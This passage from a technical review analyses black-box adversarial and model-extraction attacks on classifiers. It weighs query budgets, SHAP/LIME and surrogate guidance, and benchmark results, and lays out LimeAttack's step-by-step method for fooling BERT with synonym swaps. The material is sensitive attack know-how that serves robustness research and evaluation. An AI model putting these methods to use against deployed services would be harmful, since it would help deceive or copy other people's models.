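The amplified figure is not evidence about real images. Suppose the original pixel has a brightness of 0.5 and the donor's pixel, in the same position, 0.8:

| α | β | New brightness |
|---|---|---|
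| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 100 | 80 |
| 100 | 1 | −48.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 30.5 |

Brightness runs from 0 to 1, so only the plain substitution produces an image. The team also standardises the pixel values before passing them to the network, but standardised red values on CIFAR-10 run from about −2.4 to 2.5, and a factor of 100 goes far beyond that range too. Neither the formula nor the published algorithm includes a step that brings the values back into range. Saving the result as an ordinary picture would turn the pixel black or white, and the paper reports no success rate for that. A network that receives one input dozens of times larger than any in its training data may well return a wrong label, regardless of which pixel it is and what the explanation showed about it.

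The 10.30% is thus the better estimate of what the method does within the rules, but it is also uncertain. Vu and colleagues state that they attacked only correctly classified images, 9,806 of them on CIFAR-10. But they report that the network's accuracy is 82%, so only about 8,200 of the 10,000 test images should have qualified. Some of the successes may therefore be errors that the network makes without an attack.

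Replacing more pixels raises the success rate, which was 96.01% with K = 90, α = 1 and β = 3. However, K = 90 alters about 9% of the pixels in a 32 by 32 image, and the changes become visible from about K = 30. A factor of 3 can still push bright pixels out of range.

The paper describes the number of queries per image as constant. An attacker who already has the donor needs one query to get the original's explanation and one to submit the altered image. Vu and colleagues choose the donors in advance and don't count the queries used to choose them. Getting each candidate donor's explanation takes one query, and they don't report how many candidates they examined. With 100 candidates for each of ten classes, the preparation would take 1,000 queries.

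| Images attacked | Donor classes prepared | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 102 |
| 100 | 10 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3 |

Even the query count in the first row is low. But the attack makes a single attempt with K, α and β fixed beforehand, and Vu and colleagues tried 150 combinations of these. An attacker would also have to find a good combination, and the budget should include the queries used to find it.

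Both this paper and *EG-Booster* use DeepExplainer, a version of SHAP for neural networks, although they describe SHAP as having no access to the target model. DeepExplainer calculates attributions by passing contributions backwards through the network's layers, so whoever runs it needs the network itself. The attack is therefore a black-box attack only if the service runs DeepExplainer and returns the result. Amich and Eshete present their method mainly as a way for owners to test their models before release, and owners already have the access it requires. An outsider who receives no explanations would have to use a version of SHAP that works from predictions alone, which would use some of the query budget.

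### Does the ranking itself help?

The control experiment missing from both papers has been run for a related problem, model extraction, in which the attacker trains a copy of the target on the service's answers. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed an extraction attack called Autolycus to see which parts of an explanation help it.

Autolycus works on tables of data, such as soil measurements for choosing a crop. It starts with a few examples per class and requests a prediction and an explanation for each. It then changes the three most influential features one at a time, queries the target with the resulting inputs and repeats the process from there. Finally, it trains a copy, a model of the same type as the target, on all the answers. The measure of success is fidelity, the share of new inputs on which the copy and the target agree.

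Magara and colleagues replaced the three top-ranked features with three random ones and left everything else unchanged. They tested six datasets with five types of classifier, including decision trees, random forests and logistic regression, and repeated each of the 30 combinations on ten splits of the data. The budget was 1,000 queries (100 for the smallest dataset).

| Source of the ranking | Mean gain in fidelity over random choice | 95% interval | Range over the 30 combinations |
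|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | −0.16 points | −1.77 to +1.35 | −11.2 to +9.8 |
| LIME | −0.64 points | −2.53 to +1.18 | −15.4 to +7.7 |

On average, the ranking gave no advantage over random choice. It helped with some targets, most of all SHAP with decision trees on a mushroom dataset, and hurt with others. The team found no rule for predicting which targets it would help.

The ranges that LIME reports for tabular data, such as "rainfall between 60 and 120 mm contributed to this prediction", did help. Autolycus uses their endpoints as starting points for its next changes, which raised fidelity by 6.66 points on average, and by as much as 40.9 points for logistic regression on the crop data. But by default the endpoints are quartiles of the background data given to LIME, so they contain no information about the classifier, and an attacker with similar data can calculate them. In the 12 combinations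 where the ranges clearly helped, the attacker's own quartiles worked as well as the service's. The difference (service minus attacker) was −0.71 points, with an interval from −1.51 to +0.01. On the crop data, one example per class was enough to estimate the quartiles for most targets. The service's ranges were better only when the attacker lacked examples of most classes, and then by 5.41 points on average.

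Replacing the ranking and the ranges together did not measurably weaken the attack. A version of Autolycus with random features and quartiles the attacker computed did 0.46 points better than the original with full explanations, with an interval from −1.25 to +2.19. Magara and colleagues then built Cutpurse by adding more varied queries and a search for the decision boundary, still without requesting any explanations. Cutpurse beat the explanation-guided original by 6.9 points on datasets with continuous features but did 2.5 points worse on the two purely categorical datasets.

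This is consistent with the gains from returned gradients. Quan and colleagues also tried extraction by training a copy to reproduce the target's explanations as well as its predictions. On CIFAR-10, matching gradients or guided backpropagation maps produced an equally accurate copy with 84% fewer queries. On chest X-rays and motion-sensor data, most explanations didn't help, and some made the copy worse. A gradient gives a direction in the input space and constrains the copy at every pixel, whereas Autolycus uses only the order of a few features.

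Extraction and evasion also call for different features. An attacker copying a classifier needs to see how it responds across the whole range of inputs, so varying an unimportant feature can be informative, whereas an attacker trying to fool it on one image wants the features with the most effect. Random picks find important features more often when the input has few features. The crop data has seven, so three random picks include 1.3 of the top three on average, but in a 224 by 224 photograph, 100 random pixels would include only about 0.2 of the top 100. A ranking could therefore help more on images than on small tables. An evaluator could test this by running EG-Booster and the unamplified XSub twice on the same images, once with the pixels SHAP selects and once with random pixels, at the same perturbation bound and query budget.

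## Does it pay to compute an explanation when none is returned?

When the service returns no explanation, computing one by querying the target pays only if

E + G < U,

where E is the number of queries for the explanation, G the number for the search it guides, and U the number an unguided search would need for the same image, goal and perturbation bound. If guidance cuts the search to a fraction r of its length, then G = rU and the condition becomes E < (1 − r)U.

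The standard methods need many queries. By default, the usual LIME software scores 1,000 variants of an image. Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that needs only a model's outputs, scores 2,048 combinations by default plus two for each feature, or 2,148 for an image with 50 patches. The last column below assumes that the unguided search uses the whole budget and that guidance cuts this to a third, the lower end of the saving that Quan and colleagues measured for gradient-like maps.

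| Query budget | Left after LIME | Left after Kernel SHAP | Most the explanation may cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 66 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 666 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 7,852 | 6,666 |

With default settings, neither method leaves any queries for the attack when the budget is 1,000. The attacker can use fewer samples, but this makes the explanation noisier.

An explanation also takes as many queries on an easy image as on a hard one. Of the ten attacks from the start of this report, eight succeeded after 40 to 4,000 queries. This example assumes that an explanation takes 300 queries and cuts each search to a third of its length, and that the two failures remain failures.

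| Budget | Successes without explanation | Successes with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 400 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 1,000 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 2,000 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

With the explanation, the mean over successful runs falls from 775 to 558 queries, but the number of successes at a budget of 100 queries falls from three to zero. An attacker could lose fewer successes at small budgets by searching unguided first and computing an explanation only for images on which that search fails.

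### How much a map of important regions can save

The linear calculation from the score-based attacks gives a rough answer. If an image has n values, the perturbation bound is ε and the nearest error lies at an ℓ2 distance d, an unguided search needs about n(d/ε)² random directions. Now suppose an explanation marks a region that covers a share p of the image and holds a share s of the gradient's squared length. Searching only there takes about

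(p/s) · n(d/ε)²

directions. A region that covers 40% of the image and holds 80% of the squared gradient halves the number of queries. A region chosen at random has s close to p and saves nothing.

The restriction also prevents the attacker from causing some errors. No perturbation inside the region can have a cosine above √s with the best direction, so the attack fails whenever d/ε exceeds √s. The restriction can weaken the attack more under an ℓ∞ bound, which lets the attacker change every pixel by the full ε. If the region holds 60% of the sum of the gradient's absolute values, the restriction reduces the largest possible fall in the margin by 40%.

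An attacker who can see the model's scores can make a coarse map of which parts of an image matter with 21 queries, one for the original and one for each of 20 copies with a different patch blanked out. If the map halves the number of queries the search needs, it saves queries overall whenever the unguided search would take more than 42. If the attacker sees only labels, all 21 queries would probably return the same label, which wouldn't show which patches matter.

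### Why a detailed map costs too much

At the other extreme is an explanation with a value for every pixel. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, estimate gradient saliency from scores alone. They add random noise zᵢ with variance σ² to the image, query the classifier, multiply the noise by the score of the class, and average over B samples:

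ĝ = (1/(Bσ²)) Σ s(x + zᵢ, y) · zᵢ.

This is close to the NES estimate but uses one query per direction instead of two. The table shows the measured cosine similarity to the true gradient alongside √(B/(B + n)), the value for independent random directions on a linear margin with n = 150,528 inputs.

| Queries | Measured cosine | Linear calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.031 | 0.026 |
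| 1,000 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| 10,000 | 0.114 | 0.250 |
| 100,000 | 0.205 | 0.632 |

After 10,000 queries the map is still nearly at right angles to the gradient. The last two rows may fall short because the formula multiplies the noise by the whole score rather than by the change in the score. If the score is 0.70 and the noise alters it by 0.01, most of each term carries no information and has to average out. Subtracting the unaltered image's score would remove that part with one extra query.

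Zhang and colleagues improve the estimate by adding noise to one random block of the image at a time. With blocks of 10% of the image's size, the cosine rises to 0.385. But their proof that blocks reduce the variance holds the number of noisy samples per pixel fixed, so blocks covering a tenth of the image take ten times as many queries. If the total number of queries is fixed instead and the margin is linear, the variance stays the same, because each pixel gets a tenth as many samples and each sample contains a tenth as much interference from other pixels.

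The resulting maps can still be good explanations. A common test deletes pixels in order of importance and records how far the class probability falls. On this test, maps from estimated gradients did slightly better than maps from exact gradients, perhaps because the noise smooths them. A map can therefore highlight the right regions even if it gives a poor direction for each pixel.

The team also used this estimator to attack Google's Vision service, using only predicted labels. They converted each label into a number by measuring the distance between the predicted and correct classes in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings in which "dog" is close to "wolf". With up to 10,000 queries per image and a root-mean-square change of at most 0.1, the attack fooled the service on 41 of 50 images, compared with 32 for the best earlier attack. At a limit of 0.01, the counts were 25 and 14. The attack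 is optimisation-based because it follows the estimated gradient directly, although the paper presents it as an application of saliency maps. The gain may come more from the WordNet distance than from any explanation.

### Two attacks with unclear accounts

Other attacks are meant to save queries by explaining the target first. In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Example Attacks*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose MEAttack, which builds a model-agnostic explanation of the target and derives the adversarial example from it. According to the abstract, MEAttack's success rate is 4.54% to 47.42% higher than AutoZOOM's, and its query efficiency is 2.6 to 4.2 times as high. The abstract doesn't name the datasets or specify whether the first range is in percentage points and whether the query counts include those used to build the explanation.

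That last omission could reverse the result on small images. The table shows AutoZOOM's mean query counts from two other papers, reduced by the claimed savings, with 1,000 queries added for a LIME explanation.

| Images | AutoZOOM | After the claimed saving | With the explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,203 | 286–463 | 1,286–1,463 |
| ImageNet | 13,525 | 3,220–5,202 | 4,220–6,202 |

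If MEAttack's figures leave out the queries for an explanation of this size, it would need more queries than AutoZOOM on CIFAR-10 but still far fewer on ImageNet. AutoZOOM is also a weak baseline for an attack published in 2024, since it dates from 2018 and the simpler searches that followed need far fewer queries.

A similar doubt applies to *Black Box Explanation Guided Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Jing, Meng and colleagues, 2019). It uses an explanation to steer the random search of Boundary Attack, the label-only walk along the decision boundary, and reports a 64% gain in efficiency. If Boundary Attack takes 10,000 queries, that gain would reduce the total to 3,600 if it means 64% fewer queries, or to about 6,100 if it means 64% more progress per query. Either way, an explanation that took 1,000 queries would save more than it used, but mainly because Boundary Attack is slow.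 ADBA uses a median of 332 queries on ResNet-50, so the same explanation would take about three times as many queries as the whole attack.

### Dividing 100 queries between explaining and searching

Text offers better conditions for a computed explanation. A sentence has perhaps 20 words instead of 150,528 pixel values, and the attacker may change only a few of them. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LimeAttack*, built a label-only attack for a budget of 100 queries:

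1. Make as many variants of the text as it has words, each with some words blanked out at random, and ask the target for their labels.
2. Fit a weighted sum of the words to those labels, as in LIME, and rank the words by their weights.
3. Starting with the most important words, replace them with close synonyms. Keep up to ten candidate texts at each step, some very similar to the original, some less similar and some random.
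4. Stop when the label changes or the budget runs out.

Attacks with access to the model's scores can rank words by deleting them one at a time. When the model returns only labels, deleting one word rarely changes the label, but blanking out several sometimes does. Zhu and colleagues found that LIME had no significant advantage over single deletions when scores were available.

For a review of 20 words, the ranking uses 20 of the 100 queries and leaves 80. To count as successful, the attack must change less than 10% of the words, so it can replace only one. With 50 synonyms for each word, there are 1,000 possible replacements, and the remaining 80 queries cover only 8% of them. If the ranking puts the right word first, 50 queries are enough to test all its synonyms.

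The ranking is rough because the fit estimates 21 numbers, 20 word weights and a constant, from only 20 labels. More elaborate explanations, including SHAP, did no better at such small budgets. A 100-word text would use up the whole budget before the search began.

The main experiment used 1,000 texts per dataset. These are the success rates at 100 queries against BERT, a widely used language model, which here sorts texts into classes:

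| Texts | Best of four other label-only attacks | LimeAttack |
|---|---|---|
| MR (film reviews) | 27.0% | 29.2% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 26.1% | 27.8% |
| AG (news) | 13.7% | 14.6% |
| Yahoo (questions and answers) | 36.3% | 37.4% |

LimeAttack came first in all 15 combinations of model and dataset that the paper reports, but its lead over the next-best attack was only 0.3 to 2.8 points. The attacks also differ in their search methods, so these figures don't isolate the value of the explanation.

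In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues replaced the LIME ranking with a random choice of words and left the rest of the attack unchanged. The success rate on BERT fell from 39.3% to 30.1% on MR and from 36.5% to 32.1% on SST-2. (They describe the second drop as 6 points, but their own figures give 4.4.) The random version also used more queries on average, 157 against 153 on MR and 148 against 133 on SST-2, even though it had no ranking to compute. The explanation clearly helped in this test. However, the budget was 1,000 queries, so a ranking that takes about 20 used only 2% of it. The ranking would use a fifth of a 100-query budget, and Zhu and colleagues don't report the same test at that budget.

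Some of the successful attacks may not reveal classifier errors, because swapping in a synonym can change the meaning of a text. In a check of 200 adversarial reviews, human judges gave the expected label to 76.7%, compared with 81.2% for the original reviews. Most of the altered texts therefore kept their meaning, but a few probably did not.

### Explaining superpixels

Images come closer to the conditions of text if the attacker groups pixels into superpixels, irregular patches of similar colour that often follow the outlines of objects. Ho, Nguyen and Le (2026), in *SPARC*, blank out random sets of superpixels and record the score of the predicted class each time. With N masks Mᵢ, where Mᵢ(k) is 1 if mask i keeps superpixel k and 0 if it hides it, the importance of superpixel k is

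S(k) ≈ (1/(N·q)) Σ s(x ⊙ Mᵢ, y) · Mᵢ(k),

where q is the share of superpixels that a mask keeps on average. This is roughly the mean score over the masks that leave k visible. Suppose an image has three superpixels and each mask keeps two. If the score is 0.8 with the ears and whiskers visible, 0.6 with the ears and the wallpaper, and 0.3 with the whiskers and the wallpaper, the ears get 0.70, the whiskers 0.55 and the wallpaper 0.45.

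SPARC then perturbs the superpixels in order of importance, a few at a time, and gives larger changes to the more important ones. If that fails, it makes stronger changes to the top 5%. Ho and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, using 1,000 images that it classified correctly, and included the explanation queries in the totals:

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Mean ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
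| Square Attack | 92.9% | 1,100 | 5.00 |
| SimBA | 99.0% | 1,433 | 3.96 |
| EigenBA (directions from a surrogate) | 98.6% | 383 | 3.62 |
| SPARC | 99.6% | 72 | 2.62 |

If the count is right, the explanation takes fewer than 72 queries on average, about a fifteenth of what LIME uses by default. The paper doesn't report the number of masks, so it is unknown how the queries are split between explaining and searching.

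The result needs two further checks. SPARC's second phase has an ℓ2 budget of 20, four times the limit of 5 used for Square Attack. The mean perturbation of 2.62 shows that most were much smaller than 20, but some successes could exceed 5, and the paper doesn't give the success rate within that limit. The experiment also doesn't test attacking superpixels in random order. Changing whole patches of similar pixels together is a good search strategy in itself, as Square Attack's use of squares shows, and it could account for much of the saving.

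In targeted attacks, SPARC succeeded on 65.7% of images with a mean of 1,614 queries, while EigenBA succeeded on 80.6% with a mean of 2,730. SPARC's lower mean may partly reflect a selection of easier images, so it doesn't establish that SPARC is the better targeted attack at any particular budget.

### Explanations from a surrogate

An attacker can compute the explanation on a surrogate model without querying the target. Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Local Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, rely on the observation that different networks tend to base their predictions on the same parts of a photograph. They compute a Grad-CAM map on a surrogate, VGG-16, and keep the region where the map is above its average. They then run up to five gradient steps on the surrogate inside that region, testing the image on the target after each step. If none of these images fools the target, they start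 a query-based attack from the last one, still changing only the selected region.

This makes the attack a hybrid attack as well as an explanation-guided one. The surrogate supplies a map, which decides where to search, and a starting image, which is a failed transfer attack. Xiang and colleagues measured the two contributions separately on 410 photographs. The figures are mean query counts:

| Target and search method | Whole image | Region only | Region and transferred start |
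|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, gradient estimates | 35,770 | 19,124 | 8,377 |
| Inception-v3, gradient estimates | 65,189 | 18,186 | 12,627 |
| ResNet-50, random search | 452 | 405 | 223 |
| Inception-v3, random search | 895 | 716 | 280 |

The map saved 47% and 72% of the queries for gradient estimation, but only 10% and 20% for random search. The large savings are partly automatic because this form of gradient estimation measures every group of pixels in the region, so halving the number of pixels halves the queries, whichever half is kept. Random search has no such fixed number of queries to reduce. An explanation therefore helps least with attacks that are already efficient. In three of the four rows, the transferred start saved a larger share of the remaining queries than the map had saved before it.

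The team also ran the control that *EG-Booster* and *XSub* lack. They gave the random search other regions to work on and left everything else the same. These are the results for photographs of animals, with Inception-v3 as the target and no transferred start:

| Region searched | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted by Grad-CAM | 85.7% | 639 |
| Random, 20% of the image | 81.3% | 859 |
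| Random, 40% | 80.9% | 819 |
| Random, 60% | 80.4% | 850 |
| Random, 80% | 82.2% | 822 |
| Everything Grad-CAM did not highlight | 61.3% | 839 |

The size of the random region made almost no difference, as the linear calculation predicts when s equals p. On images that both versions solved, using the highlighted region took 17% to 34% fewer queries than using a random one, across animals, vehicles and traffic signs. The content of the map therefore matters for images, unlike the feature rankings that Magara and colleagues tested for model extraction on small tables. The gain is modest, and under the formula it would correspond to a region with 1.2 to 1.5 times its proportional share of the squared gradient.

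These experiments had no common perturbation bound. The random search turned selected pixels white and stopped at the first wrong label or after 60 rounds. The query counts therefore compare regions under the same procedure, but don't measure how often the attack would succeed within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05.

A bad surrogate can do more harm here than in an attack that merely weights its advice. In a further test, Xiang and colleagues attacked a network that distinguishes cats from dogs, using surrogates that they had trained on different numbers of photographs:

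| Training images per class | Surrogate's accuracy | Attack success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No surrogate | – | 99% | 445 |
| 50 | 57.4% | 79% | 426 |
| 100 | 77.2% | 98% | 204 |
| 1,000 | 86.4% | 99% | 106 |
| 5,000 | 88.6% | 100% | 71 |

A surrogate with 77% accuracy was enough to halve the number of queries. The least accurate one, barely better than chance, lowered the attack's success rate by 20 percentage points. The search stays within the region the surrogate selects, so more queries cannot correct a map that misses the animal. The conditions also favoured the attacker, because the target and all the surrogates used convolutional layers from the closely related networks VGG-19 and VGG-16.

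Saliency Attack (2022) likewise confines the perturbation to the salient part of an image, mainly to make the perturbation harder to see. Ho and colleagues report an untargeted success rate of 87.5% for it, 12 percentage points below SPARC's. They give no query count, so the comparison doesn't show how the two would rank at a small budget.

*PriSM* (Ntais and Avgerinos, 2026) uses surrogates in two attacks. One uses saliency maps at several scales to guide where Square Attack places its changes. The other evolves a population of perturbations on the surrogate, then continues on the target. Across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, both use 30% to 60% fewer queries than versions without a surrogate. The saliency-guided attack needs fewer queries than the evolutionary one but succeeds less often. The abstract gives a single range for both attacks, so the reduction from saliency alone could lie anywhere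 within it.

Beating an unguided search is too easy a test for a surrogate's explanation, because an attacker who can compute a saliency map on a surrogate can also compute its signed gradient and a transferred starting image, all without queries. P-RGF used such a gradient to save 43% to 61% of queries when searching all pixels, so a fair test would measure whether the map saves any more. Xiang and colleagues measured the benefit of adding the starting image to the map, but not how much the map helps an attacker who already has the starting image. Ntais and Avgerinos describe their attacks as competitive with the best hybrid attacks, which is a more useful comparison than the 30% to 60%.

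### SHAP without a bill

*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) proposes an attack for tabular data that uses SHAP to decide which features to change and by how much. The attack enlarges its changes until the label flips, finds the decision boundary by binary search, then moves the features as close to their original values as it can while keeping the wrong label. The paper reports targeted success rates all above 95% across five datasets and eight models, with an average of at most ten iterations.

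The paper states that the attacker sees only predicted labels, but doesn't explain how that attacker obtains the SHAP values or count any queries for them. Computing them could take many queries. For each combination of features it tests on tabular data, Kernel SHAP usually fills in the missing features with values from a set of background examples and queries the model once per example. The Forest Cover Type data has 54 columns, so Kernel SHAP tests 2,156 combinations by default. With 100 background examples, one explanation takes 215,600 queries. If the team instead computed the SHAP values with direct access to the models, the attack is not black-box.

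An iteration is also different from a query. Locating the boundary to one part in 1,024 alone takes ten queries, as many as the reported maximum number of iterations, and the final refinement may need several more for each feature. These results are therefore not enough to calculate the success rate at a fixed query budget.

Another weakness of the success rates is that they can include cases where the model is correct, so even a rate of 100% may be poor evidence of errors on some datasets. Balance-Scale, for example, describes weights on the two arms of a scale, and the class is the side that goes down. With a weight of 2 at distance 3 on the left and a weight of 1 at distance 5 on the right, the left side wins by 6 to 5. Raising the right-hand weight to 2 makes the right side win by 10 to 6. A model that then answers "right" is correct, but the attack would count the changed label as a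 success. In the tic-tac-toe dataset, altering one square can also change who has won.

### Important features may be hard to exploit

Kazoom and colleagues argue in an appendix that the feature with the largest SHAP value is the one whose change affects the output most. That is not what SHAP measures. In a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ),

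where wᵢ is the feature's weight and bᵢ its average value. It describes how much the current value has contributed compared with the average. The attacker needs to know how much a permitted change would contribute from here on. If the feature can move by at most cᵢ in either direction, that is |wᵢ|·cᵢ.

Suppose a classifier rejects a loan application with a margin of 0.35, and the margin for an average applicant is −0.50. All features are in standard units.

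| Feature | Weight in the margin | Difference from average | SHAP value | Largest permitted change | Largest fall in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.6 | −1.0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Income | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Open accounts | +0.5 | +0.1 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

The SHAP values add up to 0.85, the difference between this applicant's score and the average applicant's. Age explains most of the refusal, but the applicant can't change it. Income contributes the second most, but it can't change enough to reverse the decision. The number of open accounts hardly contributed, yet lowering it by 0.8 brings the margin to −0.05 and reverses the decision. An attack that follows the SHAP ranking would try this feature last, after the two that can't reverse the decision.

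The sign of a SHAP value can also mislead. The rule in the same appendix moves a feature in the direction of that sign. All three values here are positive, so the rule would raise both income, which lowers the margin, and the number of open accounts, which increases it.

Under an ℓ∞ bound, nearly every pixel in a photograph can change by the same amount, so the mismatch is smaller, and a map of gradient sizes ranks the pixels correctly for small changes. In a table with few features, the attacker hardly needs a ranking. Trying income and open accounts at both ends of their permitted ranges takes four queries, and one of those four inputs is already adversarial.

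## Which approach succeeds at which query budget?

Pure transfer fooled one classifier on 98.7% of images. Label-only search reached 97.5% on another after 1,000 queries, and a search along returned gradients reached 76.7%. These figures don't rank the approaches, because the experiments used different images and perturbation bounds. *BlackboxBench* comes closest to a common measurement. It runs 59 attacks through one code base: 16 score-based, 13 label-only and 30 transfer attacks.

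### What the benchmark covers

On ImageNet, the query-based attacks are tested on eight target models, three of them adversarially trained, and the transfer attacks on 17. The perturbation bound is 0.03 under ℓ∞ or 3 under ℓ2. The ℓ2 bound is much tighter for photographs, since changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 0.03 gives an ℓ2 distance of 11.6. Untargeted attacks may use 10,000 queries per image. Targeted attacks may use 100,000, because most of them would not produce any adversarial examples within 10,000. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same when the tests were repeated on five random sets of 1,000 images.

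Five of the 16 score-based attacks use a surrogate. On ResNet-50, the success rates of four of them (MCG, P-RGF, BASES and CG-Attack) rise faster than those of all the others, with MCG first and P-RGF close behind. Square Attack and SignHunter do best among the attacks without a surrogate. The best label-only attack, CISA, also uses a surrogate.

*BlackboxBench* plots success against the number of queries only for score-based attacks. For label-only attacks, it plots the mean squared distance between the adversarial and the original image. These curves show how quickly CISA shrinks its perturbations, but not how many images it brings within a bound of 0.03 after 1,000 queries.

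The transfer results aren't directly comparable with the rest, because they use a different set of images and allow targeted attacks twice the perturbation bound of targeted query-based ones. The "query number budget" in the transfer experiments is the number of steps on the surrogate, none of which queries the target. The average over 17 targets also includes the surrogate, which raises the average. On the BlackboxBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, for example, I-FGSM has an average success rate of 42.9% over nine targets. This falls to 36.0% without a VGG-19 network, presumably the surrogate, on which the success rate is 98.5%.

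### Why a surrogate helps most at small budgets

A surrogate gives the attacker a direction before the first query. If its gradient has a cosine of α with the target's, combining it with B orthogonal random directions, as in the suggested improvement to P-RGF, gives a typical cosine on a linear margin of

√(α² + (1 − α²) · B/n)

with the true gradient. For α = 0.1, n = 150,528 and two queries per direction, this gives:

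| Queries | Without surrogate | With surrogate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.018 | 0.102 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.058 | 0.115 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.182 | 0.207 | 1.1 |

The surrogate helps about as much as 3,000 extra queries would, whatever the budget. That is thirty times a budget of 100, but less than a third of a budget of 10,000. The benchmark's curves fit this pattern, because nearly all the untargeted score-based attacks eventually reach a high success rate.

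The lead of surrogate-based attacks also seems to depend on the ℓ∞ bound. *BlackboxBench* concludes that the four surrogate-based attacks do better at every bound it tried. But at the tightest, 1/255, MCG has the highest success rate at 31%, and Square Attack also reaches 31% without a surrogate. Probably few images have an adversarial example within that bound, so better search directions can add few successes.

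The benchmark team modelled the distribution of perturbations that fool each network and compared these distributions across networks. Attacks transferred well between networks with similar distributions, and this similarity was a better guide to choosing a surrogate than broad architecture type. For example, attacks transferred well between ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer. However, all these networks were trained on the same kind of data, which favours every attack that uses a surrogate.

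A later benchmark, *TransferBench* (Brau et al., 2025), tested attacks based on ensembles of surrogates in 17 settings, including robust targets and varied pairings of surrogates and targets. Here, refining the examples with queries brought little or no benefit over methods that skip this step. This result is compatible with the earlier finding if the refinement only adjusts the mixture of surrogates, as in BASES, because no mixture can supply a direction that all the surrogates lack. P-RGF can find such a direction with its random trials. Still, the lead on ResNet-50 may not carry over to unfamiliar targets.

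Ma and colleagues found that the ranking of label-only attacks also depends on the setting. In their untargeted tests, Prior-OPT did best with two surrogates, but the simpler Prior-Sign-OPT outperformed it in targeted attacks on convolutional networks.

### What the attacker knows

Suya and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's knowledge instead of by method. Their taxonomy has four dimensions:

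- whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt
- whether the target returns a label, the top few scores or all scores
- whether the attacker's own data overlap with the target's training data completely, partly or not at all
- whether those data are enough to train a useful model

Pretrained surrogates form an extra category, classed by the data they were trained on. So an attacker who downloads an ImageNet network to attack another ImageNet classifier counts as having complete overlap in training data, even if the attacker has none of the images.

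The dimensions give 24 combinations, and Suya and colleagues found no attack for 12 of them. These include all eight combinations in which the attacker has plenty of data that overlaps only partly or not at all with the target's. They consider this perhaps the most realistic situation, since anyone can collect photographs from the web but few can sample from a company's private collection. The taxonomy also has no level for a service that returns explanations.

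Comparing attacks that have access to different information can make the wrong one look better. ODS-RGF takes its trial directions from the gradients of several surrogate models, and its original paper compared it with Square Attack, which had no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates. For each image, they first tried an adversarial example transferred from the surrogates, and ran Square Attack only if that example failed.

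| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after a transfer attempt | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needs about half as many queries as Square Attack alone, but more than ten times as many as Square Attack with transferred examples. Most of the improvement from adding transferred examples probably comes from the first query, which tests the transferred example. Square Attack alone takes 2,317 queries on average. If it takes as many on the images where the transferred example fails, the combined mean of 117 implies that about 95% of transferred examples succeed on the first query.

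Label-only attacks have strong untargeted results, but the type of feedback matters more in targeted attacks. According to the survey, the best label-only attack succeeded only 20% of the time in a targeted test at 10,000 queries, while attacks that see all scores almost always succeeded. But an adaptation of Square Attack for a service that returns only the top score mostly did worse than a label-only attack.

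### Results at four budgets

The table below covers untargeted attacks on undefended ImageNet classifiers. In the zero-query row, the attacker sends a single image and uses no answers from the target. A dash means that no comparable result exists.

| Queries | Optimisation, labels | Optimisation, scores | Transfer | Hybrid | Explanation-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | about 35% (random stripes; Inception-v3, ℓ∞ 0.063) | 17.7% (I-FGSM) to 98.7% (OPS) (Inception-v3, ℓ∞ 0.063) | – | – |
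| About 100 | 66.0% (DPAttack; ResNet-50, ℓ∞ 0.05) | at least 49% (RIBA; Inception-v3, ℓ∞ 0.05) | – | 65.5% (SQBA; VGG-16, ℓ2 10% of the image's norm, labels) | – |
| About 1,000 | 97.5% (DPAttack; ResNet-50, ℓ∞ 0.05) | at least 77% (Square Attack; Inception-v3, ℓ∞ 0.05) | – | 80.9% (SQBA; VGG-16, ℓ2 10% of the image's norm, labels) | 76.7% (returned gradient; ResNet-50, ℓ2 1.25, scores) |
| About 10,000 | 99.5% (ADBA-md; ResNet-50, ℓ∞ 0.05) | 99.6% (Square Attack; Inception-v3, ℓ∞ 0.05) | – | at least 96.5% (P-RGF; ResNet-50, ℓ2 12.3, scores) | 83.3% at 8,000 (returned gradient; ResNet-50, ℓ2 1.25, scores) |

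The figures for RIBA and for Square Attack at 0.05 come from Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*. RIBA trains a tiny network on the target model's outputs to predict the margin for any perturbation, then uses these predictions to choose the next perturbation to try. It starts over for each image and updates its search 120 times per query, all on the attacker's machine.

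Two of these entries are lower limits derived from averages. If successful runs take m queries on average, at most a fraction m/b of them can take more than b queries. Square Attack succeeded on 99.6% of images with a mean of 221 queries, so at least 77.9% of its successes came within 1,000 queries. RIBA's median was 66 queries, so half of its successes took 66 or fewer.

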